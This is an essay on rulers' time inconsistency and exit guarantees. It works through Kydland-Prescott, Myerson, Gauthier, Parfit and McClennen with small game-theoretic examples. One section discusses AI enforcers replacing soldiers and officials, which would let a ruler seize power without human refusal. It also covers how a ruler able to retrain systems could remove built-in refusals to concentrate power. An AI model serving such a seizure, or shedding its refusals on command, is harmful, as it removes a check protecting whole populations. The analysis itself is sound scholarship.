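# Resolute choice and built-in promise-keeping as remedies for a ruler's time inconsistency

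## Why a ruler's promise to let people leave is hard to believe

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is best for the planner at the time it is announced but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Time inconsistency does the most damage when other people have to act on the announcement. If they can work out that the planner will later want to do something else, they will not believe the plan, and the planner loses the benefit of being believed.

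Rulers face this problem whenever they promise to leave property alone. One such promise is an exit guarantee, which allows a community to leave the ruler's control with its people and property. While the community stays, its members will build and save more if they expect to keep the result. By the day they leave, the ruler has already benefited from their work and gains more by seizing what they have accumulated than by letting them take it. A promise is credible if the other side has good reason to expect the promiser to keep it. An exit guarantee from a ruler whom no one can punish does not seem to meet that standard.

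Economists and political scientists have mostly looked for ways to penalize a ruler who breaks such a promise. In a smaller literature, philosophers, most prominently David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, have studied whether a rational agent could keep it without the threat of a penalty. This question used to have little practical importance for rulers, because every ruler depended on people who could refuse an order. It becomes important in practice if machines can do the work of soldiers and officials.

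### Time inconsistency

Kydland and Prescott (1977) give the standard analysis in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, using the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there. It could announce that it will never pay for dams and levees, and if people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But once houses stand on the plain, protecting them is the better course, and people can foresee this. So they build there, and the army engineers then build the levees.

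Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, in every period, it is the best choice given what has already happened and given that later choices will follow the same principle. Such a policy is flawed because people made their earlier decisions based on what they expected the government to do, and by the time the government chooses, it can no longer influence those decisions. Kydland and Prescott say the flaw is "not due to myopia", since the government weighs the whole future each time it chooses.

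The mathematics for two periods is short. Let x₁ and x₂ stand for what the public does in each period, π₂ for the policy of the second period, and S for the social goal that the government wants to maximize. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how the public's decisions respond to policy. A government that picks π₂ only when the second period arrives solves

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0.

A government that could fix π₂ at the outset would add another term to the left-hand side before setting the sum to zero:

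(∂X₁/∂π₂) [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

This extra term measures how the expectation of π₂ changes what people do in the first period, and what that change is worth. Unless the term is zero, a government that can bind itself chooses a different policy from one that cannot, and does better. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences concludes in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) that if a government that cannot bind itself announces the better policy, the announcement is not credible, because the government would later find it optimal to break its promise.

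This problem differs from weakness of will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a person who plans to save for retirement but, as each chance to save comes close, prefers to spend the money on one more small indulgence. The saver's preferences shift as the tempting reward draws near. The government in the flood plain example wants the same things throughout, so a cure for impatience, which would help the saver, would not solve its problem.

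Kydland and Prescott's result surprised economists because it holds even for a government that wants only what its citizens want. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" after Twenty-five Years*, observes that a government with aims of its own has the same incentive to mislead, which should surprise no one. The ruler who grants an exit guarantee has such aims, so the community's doubts are, if anything, easier to justify.

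### The exit game

A small numerical example, the exit game, is enough to test the later arguments. The community first chooses whether to invest under the ruler's protection. If it invests, the ruler then chooses whether to keep or break the exit guarantee.

| What happens | Ruler | Community |
|---|---|---|
| The community does not invest | 2 | 2 |
| The community invests and leaves with its property | 4 | 4 |
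| The community invests and the ruler seizes the property | 6 | 0 |

The ruler's payoff of 4 can represent the taxes and trade that a thriving community yields before it leaves. Seizure raises the ruler's payoff by 2 and lowers the community's by 4. The difference is wasted, for example when a ruler takes over workshops and has nobody left to run them.

Such a game is solved by working backward from the end. Suppose the community has invested and now wants to leave. A ruler who is a straightforward maximizer, meaning an agent that at every moment picks the act with the best expected result for itself, gets 6 from seizing and 4 from letting the community leave, so it seizes. The community can foresee this. It expects 0 from investing and 2 from not investing, so it does not invest. Both sides end with 2, although each could have had 4.

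So the ruler's freedom to seize harms the ruler too. It would give up anything less than 2 units for a device that removed the option, provided the community could see that the option was gone. In Kydland and Prescott's terms, the community's decision to invest is the first-period response that a ruler ignores when it chooses afresh at the end.

Certainty that the ruler will seize is an extreme assumption. Suppose instead that the community believes the ruler will keep its promise with probability p. Investing is then worth 4p, since the community gets 4 if the ruler keeps its promise and nothing otherwise. Not investing is worth 2, so the community should invest only if p is at least one half, and at exactly one half it is indifferent. The threshold rises with what the community can get by not investing. If it could get 3, p would have to be at least three quarters.

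This requirement is fairly modest, and it concerns the community's estimate, not the ruler's character. Anything that raises the estimate above one half is enough, whether it acts on the ruler from outside or from within.

### Penalties from outside

The usual remedy is external enforcement, in which someone other than the promiser penalizes breaking the promise or physically prevents it. In the exit game, a certain penalty of more than 2 is enough, because seizure is then worth less than 4. An uncertain penalty can also work. Suppose officials refuse the order to seize with probability q, and a ruler whose order is refused falls from power and ends with nothing. Seizure is then worth 6(1 − q), which drops below 4 once q exceeds one third, so the officials need not be especially brave or law-abiding.

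Reputation is a milder form of the same thing, since later communities penalize a seizure by declining to invest. Suppose the ruler plays the exit game with one community after another, and a single seizure ends all investment for good. If the ruler values each round at a fraction d of the one before, keeping its word is worth 4/(1 − d) and seizing is worth 6 + 2d/(1 − d). Keeping its word is at least as good as seizing when d is one half or more. Stokey notes that, in general, repetition and enough patience can hold a policymaker to the good outcome without any formal rule.

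North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, distinguish a ruler who becomes credible by setting a precedent of responsible conduct from one who has to obey rules that leave no room for violations. They report that they have "very seldom observed" the first kind. They explain that a ruler at war, with survival at stake, discounts the future heavily. In the arithmetic above, this means d falls just when the property is most tempting. Reputation can also fail because the ruler finds someone else to deal with. North and Weingast cite Edward I of England, who confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale and could lend to him instead.

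North and Weingast's main case is English government borrowing. Under the Stuart kings, the Crown raised most of its loans under threat and repaid them unpredictably. In 1604/5 it borrowed £111,891, nominally for one year, and in December 1609 it still owed £20,363. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its agreements, Parliament represented the owners of wealth, and the judges were independent of the king. Between 1688 and 1697, government borrowing rose more than tenfold. North and Weingast attribute the increase to lenders' growing confidence that the government would pay. That seems the natural reading, though the cause can't be isolated from one country in one decade.

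Later work suggests that the remedy depends more on circumstances. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, argues that giving several bodies a veto improves credibility only under some patterns of partisan interest. Woodruff (2010) is sceptical of the whole doctrine that only a constrained ruler can secure property. For dictatorships, Meng, in *Accessing the State*, argues that institutions restrain a leader only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, and so the means to become challengers. If Meng is right, writing an exit guarantee into a constitution adds little unless someone else holds power that the ruler cannot simply take back.

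A departing community is also poorly placed to hold the ruler to the promise. Parliament's creditors could stop lending, but people who are leaving will soon neither lend to the ruler nor pay taxes, so they have little to withhold. They depend on others, above all the ruler's own supporters, to object if the ruler breaks the promise.

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, shows how a ruler's credibility depends on his supporters. In his model, a ruler collects an income R per unit of time, and challengers arrive at random at an average rate λ. To defeat them the ruler needs captains, who fight only if they expect to be paid afterwards. If the captains meet at a court, they all learn when the ruler cheats one of them, and all may then stop fighting for him. If they do, the ruler keeps all of R, but only until the next challenger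 arrives. That is worth R/(δ + λ), where δ is the rate at which he discounts the future, and he will pay his captains only if ruling with their support is worth at least as much. Myerson finds that a leader without a court could always gain by committing himself to more captains than he can credibly retain, so having a court is in his interest even though it might bring him down.

If λ is zero, so that no rival ever appears, the model's condition fails for any wage bill, because the ruler can keep all of R for ever and has no reason to honour a debt. Myerson also points out that a leader who could replace captains at no cost would have no incentive to pay any of them. The model concerns promises to supporters, so it supports an exit guarantee for subjects only if supporters take a broken promise to subjects as a warning to themselves, and only if the ruler cannot do without those supporters.

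### Rulers who can replace their enforcers

An AI enforcer is one or more AI systems that carry out the ruler's orders in place of soldiers, police and officials. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains that even dictators now rely on other people to maintain their power, and that human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been an important check on how they use it. AI systems loyal to a single person would remove both the reliance and the check. They could also make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective by doing the strikers' work.

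In the exit game, this sets q to zero. Seizure is worth 6 again, and the ruler no longer has to wonder who will carry it out. In Myerson's model, this is the case where replacing captains is free, so they have nothing to bargain with. If the same machines can also defeat every challenger, the ruler does not need captains.

Forethought's argument rests on reasoning and invented scenarios about systems much more capable than those of April 2025, able to outperform top human experts and to control robots that fully replace soldiers. Forethought does not expect such systems to be slavishly loyal by default, since there would be pressure to make them follow the law. But it worries that a head of state with formal authority over the armed forces could push for obedience, especially in a crisis. In one scenario, designers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state without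 settling which comes first. Some external enforcement might remain even if robots replaced soldiers, since foreign powers could still retaliate and other communities could still refuse to invest, unless the ruler had grown strong enough to disregard them both.

One response is to build the same refusal into the machine. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review article on Anthropic's constitution for its AI system Claude, quotes a passage saying that, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution. The refusal's effect also depends on who controls it. If an independent developer trains it in and the ruler cannot remove it, it works as external enforcement, much as a reluctant officer corps does.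 If the ruler can retrain the system at will, the refusal lasts only as long as the ruler wants it to, and the community must again judge whether to trust the ruler.

### A remedy inside the agent

If nothing outside the ruler changes the payoffs, the remaining possibility is that the ruler keeps its word anyway, for broadly one of two reasons. It might value promise-keeping for its own sake, in which case it will let the community go if its distress at breaking its word would outweigh the 2 units it would gain. Or it might care only about the payoffs in the table and still choose 4 over 6 because it had settled on that plan earlier. Philosophers call such a chooser resolute. They call a chooser naive if it does not foresee the temptation, and sophisticated if it adopts only plans that its later self will want to carry out. If the ruler acts through AI enforcers, they may need the disposition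 to keep promises too, and there are already proposals for AI systems that would follow treaties.

Any such remedy depends on whether the ruler has reason to keep the promise, whether the community can tell, and whether the disposition to keep it will last.

It is hardest to find a reason for the ruler to keep the promise on the day of departure, because everything the promise was for has already happened. The community has invested and the ruler has received its payoff of 4. Keeping the promise brings the ruler nothing further, while breaking it brings 2 more. Even if the ruler did well to make the promise, or does well to be the kind of ruler that keeps promises, that does not yet explain why it should keep this one now.

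Suppose the ruler would keep its word. The community still has to find this out before investing, and the ruler's assurances are not much help, because a ruler that means to seize has every reason to offer the same ones. A ruler certain to keep its word gets 2 if the community assigns it a p of 0.4, while a fraud gets 6 if the community assigns it a p of 0.6. Stokey's work on central banks shows that observation can support trust in repeated dealings even without formal commitment. A bank can keep its reputation more easily when it steers by an exchange rate, which the public can see directly, than by money growth, which in her model the public has to infer from a noisy inflation rate. The community in the exit game has a harder task than that public, because the act it most needs to observe happens only once, after the community has decided whether to invest.

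Years may also pass between the investment and the departure, during which a ruler can change its mind, die and leave a successor, or retrain its machines. Stokey considers a government whose type, far-sighted or myopic, changes at random from period to period, and finds that the possibility of a myopic government affects how the public behaves even under a far-sighted one. The same holds for the exit guarantee, and small yearly risks add up. If a disposition to keep promises has a 95 per cent chance of surviving any given year, it has about a 51 per cent chance of surviving thirteen years and about a 49 per cent chance of surviving fourteen. A community that is sure of its ruler today but expects to leave in fourteen years should therefore not invest.

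## Gauthier on why a disposition to keep agreements can pay

By the day of departure, the ruler has already received every benefit the exit guarantee was meant to bring. Thomas Hobbes discussed agreements of this kind in *Leviathan* (1651), where a character he calls the Foole asks whether breaking one's word is sometimes reasonable. In *The Resurgence of the Foole*, Zenzinger models the Foole's challenge as a game with the same structure as the exit game. One party moves first, as the community does, and the second then does best by breaking the agreement. The first party can foresee this and so doesn't cooperate, and both again miss the gains from cooperation.

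Hobbes replies that nobody survives a state of war without allies, and that no confederacy will accept people who break agreements. Zenzinger explains that this answers the Foole by changing the payoffs, because breaking an agreement is no longer in a person's interest once the loss of allies is counted. Under a government, fear of the sovereign has the same effect. Both are forms of external enforcement, and neither does much to secure an exit guarantee if the promiser is a sovereign strong enough to do without allies.

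David Gauthier thought this reply left the Foole unrefuted. In a passage that Zenzinger quotes, he argues that Hobbes needed to say it is rational to keep an agreement even when keeping it is not in one's interest, provided that it is in one's interest to be disposed to keep it. Gauthier also objected that a sovereign costs something to maintain, so people who could keep agreements without one would do better.

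### The argument of *Morals by Agreement*

Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, compares the straightforward maximizer, which would seize the property in the exit game, with a constrained maximizer. A constrained maximizer is disposed to keep mutually beneficial agreements with others it expects to keep them, even when breaking them would benefit it more. It treats anyone it expects to cheat exactly as a straightforward maximizer would. Gauthier claims that constrained maximizers can nevertheless expect to do better than straightforward ones.

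Gauthier starts from the fact that people make agreements only with those they expect to comply. To the extent that others can recognise a straightforward maximizer, they will exclude it, and it will miss the gains from cooperation. So it pays to be disposed to comply. Gauthier infers that it is rational to act on this disposition, even when breaking the agreement would pay more.

A straightforward maximizer gets more against any given choice by its partner. It can still do worse overall, on Zenzinger's account of Gauthier, because the partner's choice depends on what kind of agent it thinks it is dealing with. Suppose everyone can read everyone else's disposition. A constrained maximizer then gets the cooperative payoff from others of its kind and the no-agreement payoff from everybody else, while a straightforward maximizer gets the no-agreement payoff from everybody.

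Constrained maximization goes beyond the advice that honesty is the best policy. A ruler who honours one exit guarantee so that the next community will invest is still a straightforward maximizer with a long view, whereas a constrained maximizer would honour even the last guarantee it ever gave. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, likens constrained maximization to team reasoning, in which players ask what they should do together, instead of each asking what to do given what the others will probably do.

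Some critics have thought the idea inconsistent with game theory because, in their view, a player's payoffs already determine what it is rational for the player to choose. Sugden answers that payoffs can represent what a person prefers when deciding alone, without determining how a rational person should act in a game with others. If he is right, the ruler that takes 4 when it could have had 6 isn't irrational by definition, and anyone who calls it irrational has to argue for that.

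### How well others must be able to tell

Nobody can read dispositions perfectly, so Gauthier assumes that agents are translucent, meaning that others can detect their dispositions better than by chance but not with certainty. The payoffs determine how accurate this detection must be for agents to benefit from a disposition to keep agreements.

Suppose people meet in pairs and can cooperate or not. Someone who exploits a cooperating partner gets 1, and the partner gets 0. If both cooperate, each gets u″, and if neither does, each gets u′, where 0 < u′ < u″ < 1. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, and let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward maximizer for another constrained maximizer and is exploited. In all other meetings, nobody cooperates.

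A constrained maximizer starts from u′, gains u″ − u′ when it meets and recognises another, and loses u′ when a straightforward maximizer takes it in. It can expect

u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.

A straightforward maximizer also starts from u′, and gains only when it deceives a constrained maximizer. It can expect

u′ + rq(1 − u′).

Constraint pays when the first amount is larger than the second. Dividing through by rq(u″ − u′) turns this into Gauthier's condition:

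p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting others with the gain from cooperating with them. The second term reflects what constrained maximizers lose by trusting the wrong people, and it grows as constrained maximizers become rarer.

If u′ is one third, u″ is two thirds and half the population is constrained, the two terms are 2 and 1, so p must be more than three times q. Constrained maximizers who recognise each other 60 per cent of the time would break even if straightforward maximizers deceived them 20 per cent of the time. If only one person in ten is constrained, p must be more than 11 times q. Experiments are needed to find out whether people can tell cooperators from cheats at anything like these rates.

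The formula leaves out some accidents, such as when one constrained maximizer trusts another who fails to recognise the first as constrained and so does not cooperate. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, extends the argument to accidental exploitation and examines what values the translucency parameters can take. He still finds the argument defective, because it can be read as applying only to a single actor who enters a population of people who follow simple rules rather than choosing rationally. The formula treats r as given, but if everyone is choosing a disposition at once, r depends on what they choose. When almost nobody is constrained, the threshold is too high for anyone to gain by becoming constrained, and a population of straightforward maximizers may stay as it is.

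### Translucency in the exit game

The exit game is simpler in one respect, because the ruler moves second and the community cannot exploit it. The second term therefore drops out. Let p now be the chance that the community trusts a promise-keeping ruler and q the chance that it trusts a promise-breaking one. Without trust the ruler gets 2. A promise-keeper gets 4 when the community trusts it, so it can expect 2 + 2p. A promise-breaker gets 6 when the community trusts it and can expect 2 + 4q. Being a promise-keeper pays if

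p/q > (6 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 2.

A ruler is better off as a promise-keeper if that makes the community more than twice as likely to trust the ruler. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, the promise-keeper's expected payoff is 3.6 and the promise-breaker's is 2.8.

The community must also find trust worthwhile, which again depends on the share of honest rulers. Suppose the community invests whenever a ruler looks trustworthy, and a proportion r of all rulers are promise-keepers. Among rulers that look trustworthy, the proportion who will keep their word is rp/[rp + (1 − r)q]. Investing makes sense only if this is at least one half, so p/q must be at least (1 − r)/r. If half of all rulers keep their promises, any ability to tell them apart is enough. If one in ten does, the ratio must be at least 9. If the ratio is only 4 in that case, the community should distrust even a ruler that looks honest, so an honest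 ruler gains nothing from its honesty.

A larger prize makes it much harder for promise-keeping to pay. If the community has grown so rich that seizure leaves the ruler with 102 instead of 6, while the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold becomes (102 − 2)/(4 − 2), which is 50. Even if communities always trusted a promise-keeping ruler, a fraud would do better if it got away with it more than one time in fifty. This is a particular problem for exit guarantees, because a guarantee that works encourages people to accumulate property, which makes seizure more attractive.

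Gauthier later seems to have thought that weaker assumptions about detection would be enough. According to Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Gauthier gave up the claim that we could not deceive others and appealed to the overall benefits of being able to promise sincerely. Parfit finds little benefit in this for someone who could get away with insincerity, beyond peace of mind and a good conscience. The formula supports Parfit, because if p and q are equal, promise-keeping cannot pay in the exit game, however useful trust may be.

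### Rulers who need trust less

So far, the ruler has received 2 if the community does not invest, but a ruler with other sources of income would receive more. The table changes only the ruler's payoff without investment, keeping the payoffs for a kept promise at 4 and for seizure at 6.

| Ruler's payoff without trust | Threshold for p/q |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 3.5 | 5 |
| 3.9 | 21 |
| 4 | none is high enough |

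The threshold rises because the gain from honest cooperation, the denominator of the formula, shrinks faster than the gain from seizure. At 4 the denominator is zero, so the community's trust is worth nothing to the ruler. The ruler would then have no reason to be a promise-keeper, even if the community could read the ruler's mind. Natural resources or foreign subsidies can put a ruler in this position, and so could machines that do the community's work.

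The argument also fails if a powerful ruler can take by force what it would otherwise get by agreement. Suppose it can compel the community to work, keep the proceeds and have 5 left after paying its guards, which is more than it would get by making a promise and keeping it. A constrained maximizer in this position would have no reason to make an agreement, so it would break none. Constrained maximizers keep mutually beneficial agreements, and an exit guarantee would no longer benefit both sides.

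Gauthier tries to limit this by requiring people who mean to cooperate to respect what he calls the Lockean proviso, which roughly forbids improving one's own position by worsening that of others. A ruler could not then use its gains from forced labour as the starting point for a bargain. But the proviso applies only to those who intend to cooperate, and a ruler that does better without cooperating has no reason to accept it.

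Under constrained maximization, subjects therefore get terms in proportion to what they can offer the ruler, and the powerless get very little. The old and the sick may still get protection, but only if productive members of the community insist on it as part of their own terms. This seriously limits the theory's use in reassuring subjects, since those who most need an exit guarantee usually have the least to bargain with.

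### From a useful disposition to a rational act

Even if the conditions hold and the ruler does better as a promise-keeper, Gauthier still has to show that it is rational to act on the disposition because it is useful to have. Parfit accepts that it might be in our interests to be trustworthy, and rational to make ourselves so, but he denies that keeping a promise must then be rational.

His main example concerns threats. Two people live on a desert island, and each can see what the other is disposed to do. One of them regularly threatens to explode a bomb to make the other his slave. The other manages to become someone who ignores threats, which is sensible because threatening such a person is pointless. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If it is rational to act on any disposition that it was rational to acquire, the second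 man should refuse, even though he will die.

Parfit reports that Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later retreated to the view that one should act on a disposition only if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. Parfit then changes the story so that the disposition has already saved the second man's life once. Acquiring it has therefore made his life go better, so on the revised view he should still refuse the coconut, even though a rescue party has just landed and he would soon be free if he gave in. It is hard to believe that he should get himself killed because the disposition helped him in the past.

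One could avoid this by requiring that the disposition be useful at the time of the act. That handles the coconut case, but it also releases the ruler, for whom being trustworthy is no longer useful on the day of departure. Parfit makes the same point about promises in general, saying that Gauthier shows at most that trustworthiness is in our interests while we are negotiating agreements. The argument may still apply if the ruler is negotiating with another community that is watching, but then the ruler has an ordinary reputation to protect.

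MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, reaches a similar result from inside Gauthier's theory. A constrained maximizer adopts its disposition because it makes others cooperate. Once they have cooperated, the disposition can only make its owner pass up a gain, so by the same reasoning the owner should now get rid of it. MacIntosh considers the reply that a rational agent would choose whatever disposition is best overall. He answers that "overall" has to mean from now on, and what is best from now on changes once the other side has acted.

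One way out is to make the disposition irrevocable. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh (1989) argues that the agent's compliance would then not be a rational choice, because the disposition would work like a mechanism that forces it to comply whatever it prefers at the time. This would hold even though the agent might have been wise to install the mechanism. MacIntosh proposes that the agent instead revise its preferences so that it wants to cooperate and is no longer tempted to break the agreement.

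A community deciding whether to invest might be content with a mechanism that makes the ruler keep its promise. The community wants to be able to leave with its property, and may not care whether letting it go is rational for the ruler. But the ruler must be unable to undo the mechanism, because a ruler that can undo it will do so if it reasons as MacIntosh describes. Gauthier's 1986 argument gives no good answer to this problem. It explains why a ruler might want to be a promise-keeper before the community invests, but does much less to explain why it should remain one afterwards.

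### Assessing whole plans

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, offers a different account of why keeping the promise is rational. He begins with two farmers who would each do better if they harvested together. But the farmer whose crops ripen first is about to sell up and retire to Florida, does not care about his neighbour, and will gain nothing by helping him in return. He is a poor liar, and his neighbour is a good judge of sincerity. So he will get help only if he can sincerely promise to return it, and he can't sincerely promise to do what he expects to have no good reason to do.

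Gauthier asks which courses of action the farmer can choose as a whole. The farmer can harvest alone, or he can promise sincerely and then help. He would do better still if he promised sincerely and then didn't help. That could happen if he changed his mind later, but he can't plan it, because a person who promises sincerely intends to do what he promises. The best plan open to him is to promise and to help, and this gives him a reason to help when the time comes.

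In the exit game, the ruler gets 2 if it makes no promise and 4 if it makes a sincere promise and keeps it. It cannot plan to promise sincerely and then take 6. It can plan to lie, but Gauthier deliberately excludes that possibility in a footnote, which restricts his discussion to situations in which an agent reasonably expects sincerity to serve its aim better than deception. This is a large restriction for a ruler. With 102 to gain from seizure, sincerity is the better plan only if it makes the community more than fifty times as likely to trust the ruler, so the new argument still applies only to rulers who meet the translucency condition.

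Gauthier also considers an objector, possibly Parfit, who says that the farmer should convince himself that helping is rational although it is not. The objector draws a parallel with belief, since a false belief can be useful without becoming true. Gauthier rejects this parallel. Beliefs are judged by their truth, which is independent of how people arrive at them. He sees no comparable standard for single actions, only the agent's aim that its life go as well as possible. He concludes that we should judge a way of deliberating by all its effects on that aim, including the opportunities it opens up. A way of deliberating that allows the ruler to make a sincere promise is worth 4, and one that does not is worth 2.

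Gauthier applies this to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A rich man will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin in the morning. The toxin will make you ill for a day. He is very good at telling what people intend, and he pays for the intention whether or not you drink. Kavka thinks a rational person would have no reason to drink in the morning, and so could not form the intention at midnight. Gauthier thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". On his view, you form the intention, collect the money and then drink.

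This argument is better than the one from 1986 because it gives the ruler a reason that refers to its own plan and does not depend on the general principle that useful dispositions make acts rational. But Parfit would deny that a theory of rationality is flawed just because following it can leave people worse off. Someone might reward irrational behaviour, he says, and a good theory should admit that this can happen. He also considers someone whose threat has failed to deter, and who carries it out because her policy had depended on her willingness to do so. He asks, "Why should she remain faithful now?", and the same question applies to a ruler whose promise has already had its intended effect.

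Gauthier answers that a way of deliberating should be judged by what it achieves over the whole plan. MacIntosh's objection still has some force. When the community is at the gates with its wagons loaded, the ruler's way of deliberating can no longer win the community's trust, and the ruler would do better from then on by deliberating differently. The two sides disagree about whether the ruler should judge from the start of the plan or from the present moment, and neither seems to have an argument that the other must accept. Edward McClennen replied to Gauthier that an agent can hold to a plan it has adopted without acquiring a special disposition.

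For the community, this is partly a matter of predicting what the ruler will do. A ruler who is convinced by Gauthier and acts on it will let the community go, but one who comes to agree with Parfit some years after giving the guarantee probably will not.

### Promises and threats

Gauthier (1994) proposes that when the time comes to keep a commitment, an agent should compare how things will go if it does so with how they would have gone if it had never made the commitment. It should keep the commitment if doing so is at least as good. Suppose I offer $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50. I should still pay, as long as having the thing for $100 is better than not having it. But if I promise to meet someone come what may, forgetting that I need the time to prepare for an important interview, I would have done better to promise nothing. Gauthier calls such a promise foolish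 and thinks it rational to break it.

The exit guarantee passes the test, because the ruler gets 4 by keeping it and would have got 2 without it. Raising the value of seizure to 102 makes no difference, since what the ruler could get by seizing is not part of the test. But if a war breaks out and losing the community would leave the ruler with 1, less than the 2 it would have got without the guarantee, the test allows the ruler to break its word. Gauthier's test would therefore excuse some of the wartime rulers whose promises North and Weingast distrusted.

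Gauthier sees that this makes promises less useful. In one of his examples, making and keeping a promise gives the promiser an 80 per cent chance of 8 and a 20 per cent chance of 0, while he would get 5 without it. The promise is worth making because its expected value is 6.4, but if he is unlucky he will conclude that he should not keep it. The other person gets 10 if he keeps it and 0 if he does not, so she can expect 8 from helping him. She refuses because she could get 9 by not helping. A community in the exit game with the same 80 per cent assurance could expect 3.2 from investing, so it would invest if its alternative was worth 2 but not if it was worth 3.5.

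The test also separates promises from threats. This matters because a ruler that can act against its interests because it said it would might use that ability to keep people from leaving. It could threaten to burn the fields of any community that tries to go. Burning them would leave the ruler worse off, so a straightforward maximizer would not do it once the community had left. A ruler that always did what it said would therefore be more frightening than a straightforward maximizer. Gauthier himself had defended the rationality of carrying out failed threats in his earlier work on nuclear deterrence.

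In *Assure and Threaten* Gauthier changes his mind. By the time a promise has to be kept, the other person has usually done what it was meant to encourage, and keeping it leaves the promiser better off than if he had said nothing. A threat has to be carried out only when it has failed, and carrying it out leaves the threatener worse off than if he had never made it. The threat therefore fails the test in the same way as a foolish promise. A rational agent would know this in advance, so it could not sincerely make the threat.

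On this test alone, a ruler of Gauthier's kind would be just what the community wanted, because it could give a believable exit guarantee but could not make believable threats against people who used it. However, Gauthier also considers policies, partly because his test seems to rule out too many risky promises. An agent that keeps promises as a policy should compare the results of the whole policy with those of having had no policy. If the policy has left it better off overall, a single unlucky promise gives it no reason to break its word. Gauthier accepts that the same reasoning applies to threats.

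Suppose a ruler has ten communities that would all like to leave. The ruler gains 1 for each community that stays and loses 3 for each one it punishes for leaving. It adopts a policy of threatening them all, and nine stay. If it punishes the tenth, it is still 6 better off than it would have been without the policy, so by Gauthier's test it is rational to carry out the punishment. The test excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, where the ruler would lose more by carrying out the threat than the whole policy could gain. If this ruler would lose 20 by punishing a community, it could not sincerely threaten to do so.

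Gauthier suggests that threats might be altogether irrational in a world of fully rational people, because the rational response may be a policy of resisting them. A ruler's subjects may not be able to adopt such a policy. A ruler of many communities is well placed to benefit from a policy of threats, and the weaker the communities are, the less the ruler loses by punishing one of them. Before relying on a ruler's firmness of purpose, a community would need some evidence that the ruler will use it to keep the exit guarantee and not to carry out threats against people who leave.

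## McClennen on carrying out a plan once it is adopted

Gauthier defended promise-keeping by asking which dispositions and ways of deliberating benefit the agent who has them. Edward McClennen starts from a narrower case, in which a rational agent has adopted a plan for good reasons and nothing unexpected has happened since. He sees no reason for the agent to drop the plan merely because it would choose differently if it were deciding afresh. If he is right, a ruler could keep an exit guarantee even with no penalty for breaking it. But the ruler would have to give up a principle about choice over time that many decision theorists regard as part of rationality.

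### Three rulers in the exit game

In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993), McClennen explains the options with the story of Ulysses, who wants to get home but expects the Sirens' song to draw him off course. A naive Ulysses (McClennen's word is "myopic") plans to sail past and abandons the plan when he hears the song. A sophisticated Ulysses predicts this and has his crew tie him to the mast. A resolute Ulysses sails past because that was his plan. McClennen sets aside the possibility that the song overpowers him, since no way of reasoning would help against that.

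In the exit game, a naive ruler grants the guarantee and intends to keep it. It has not thought about the day of departure, or it assumes it will see things then as it does now. When the day comes, it compares 6 with 4 and seizes the property. Because the promise was sincere, a community that checked only for sincerity would trust the ruler and lose the property.

A sophisticated ruler makes the comparison in advance and sees that it would seize, so it no longer counts "promise and then keep the promise" as a plan it can carry out. It can accept 2, or it can pay for a device that commits it to its promise. For example, it might deposit treasure with a foreign bank that will give it to the community if the ruler breaks its word. If this costs 1, the ruler ends with 3. It could also lie, if it thought the community would believe it.

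A resolute ruler plans to make a promise and keep it, and on the day of departure the ruler keeps its promise. It would seize the property of an identical community to which it had promised nothing. The table shows the ruler's payoff in each case.

| Ruler | If the community can foresee what the ruler will do | If the community trusts every ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 2 | 6 |
| Sophisticated, without a binding device | 2 | 6, by lying |
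| Sophisticated, with a device that costs 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Resolute | 4 | 4 |

Being resolute gives a ruler the best outcome only when the community has foresight. In the exit game, a naive ruler that has the community's trust does better than a resolute one, and the community bears the loss from the ruler's lack of foresight. Decision theorists usually warn that naive choosers themselves will lose, because others can drain their money through a series of trades or bets.

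McClennen gives an example with much the same structure. The first player can pay a third party to bind her, which gives both players 3, or she can remain unbound. If she remains unbound and the second player cooperates, she can keep to the arrangement, for 4 each, or exploit the second player, for 5 against 1. The second player expects to be exploited and would protect herself, leaving both with 2, so the first player pays to be bound, although both would prefer 4. McClennen concludes that the first player's conflict is really with her own future self, since the second player would gladly cooperate if she were sure of the first.

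### Separability

Two assumptions lead the ruler to seize. The first is that it ranks its options by their outcomes. The second is what McClennen calls separability. An agent satisfies separability if, at any point in a plan, it makes the same choice it would make if the rest of the plan were a new problem with nothing before it.

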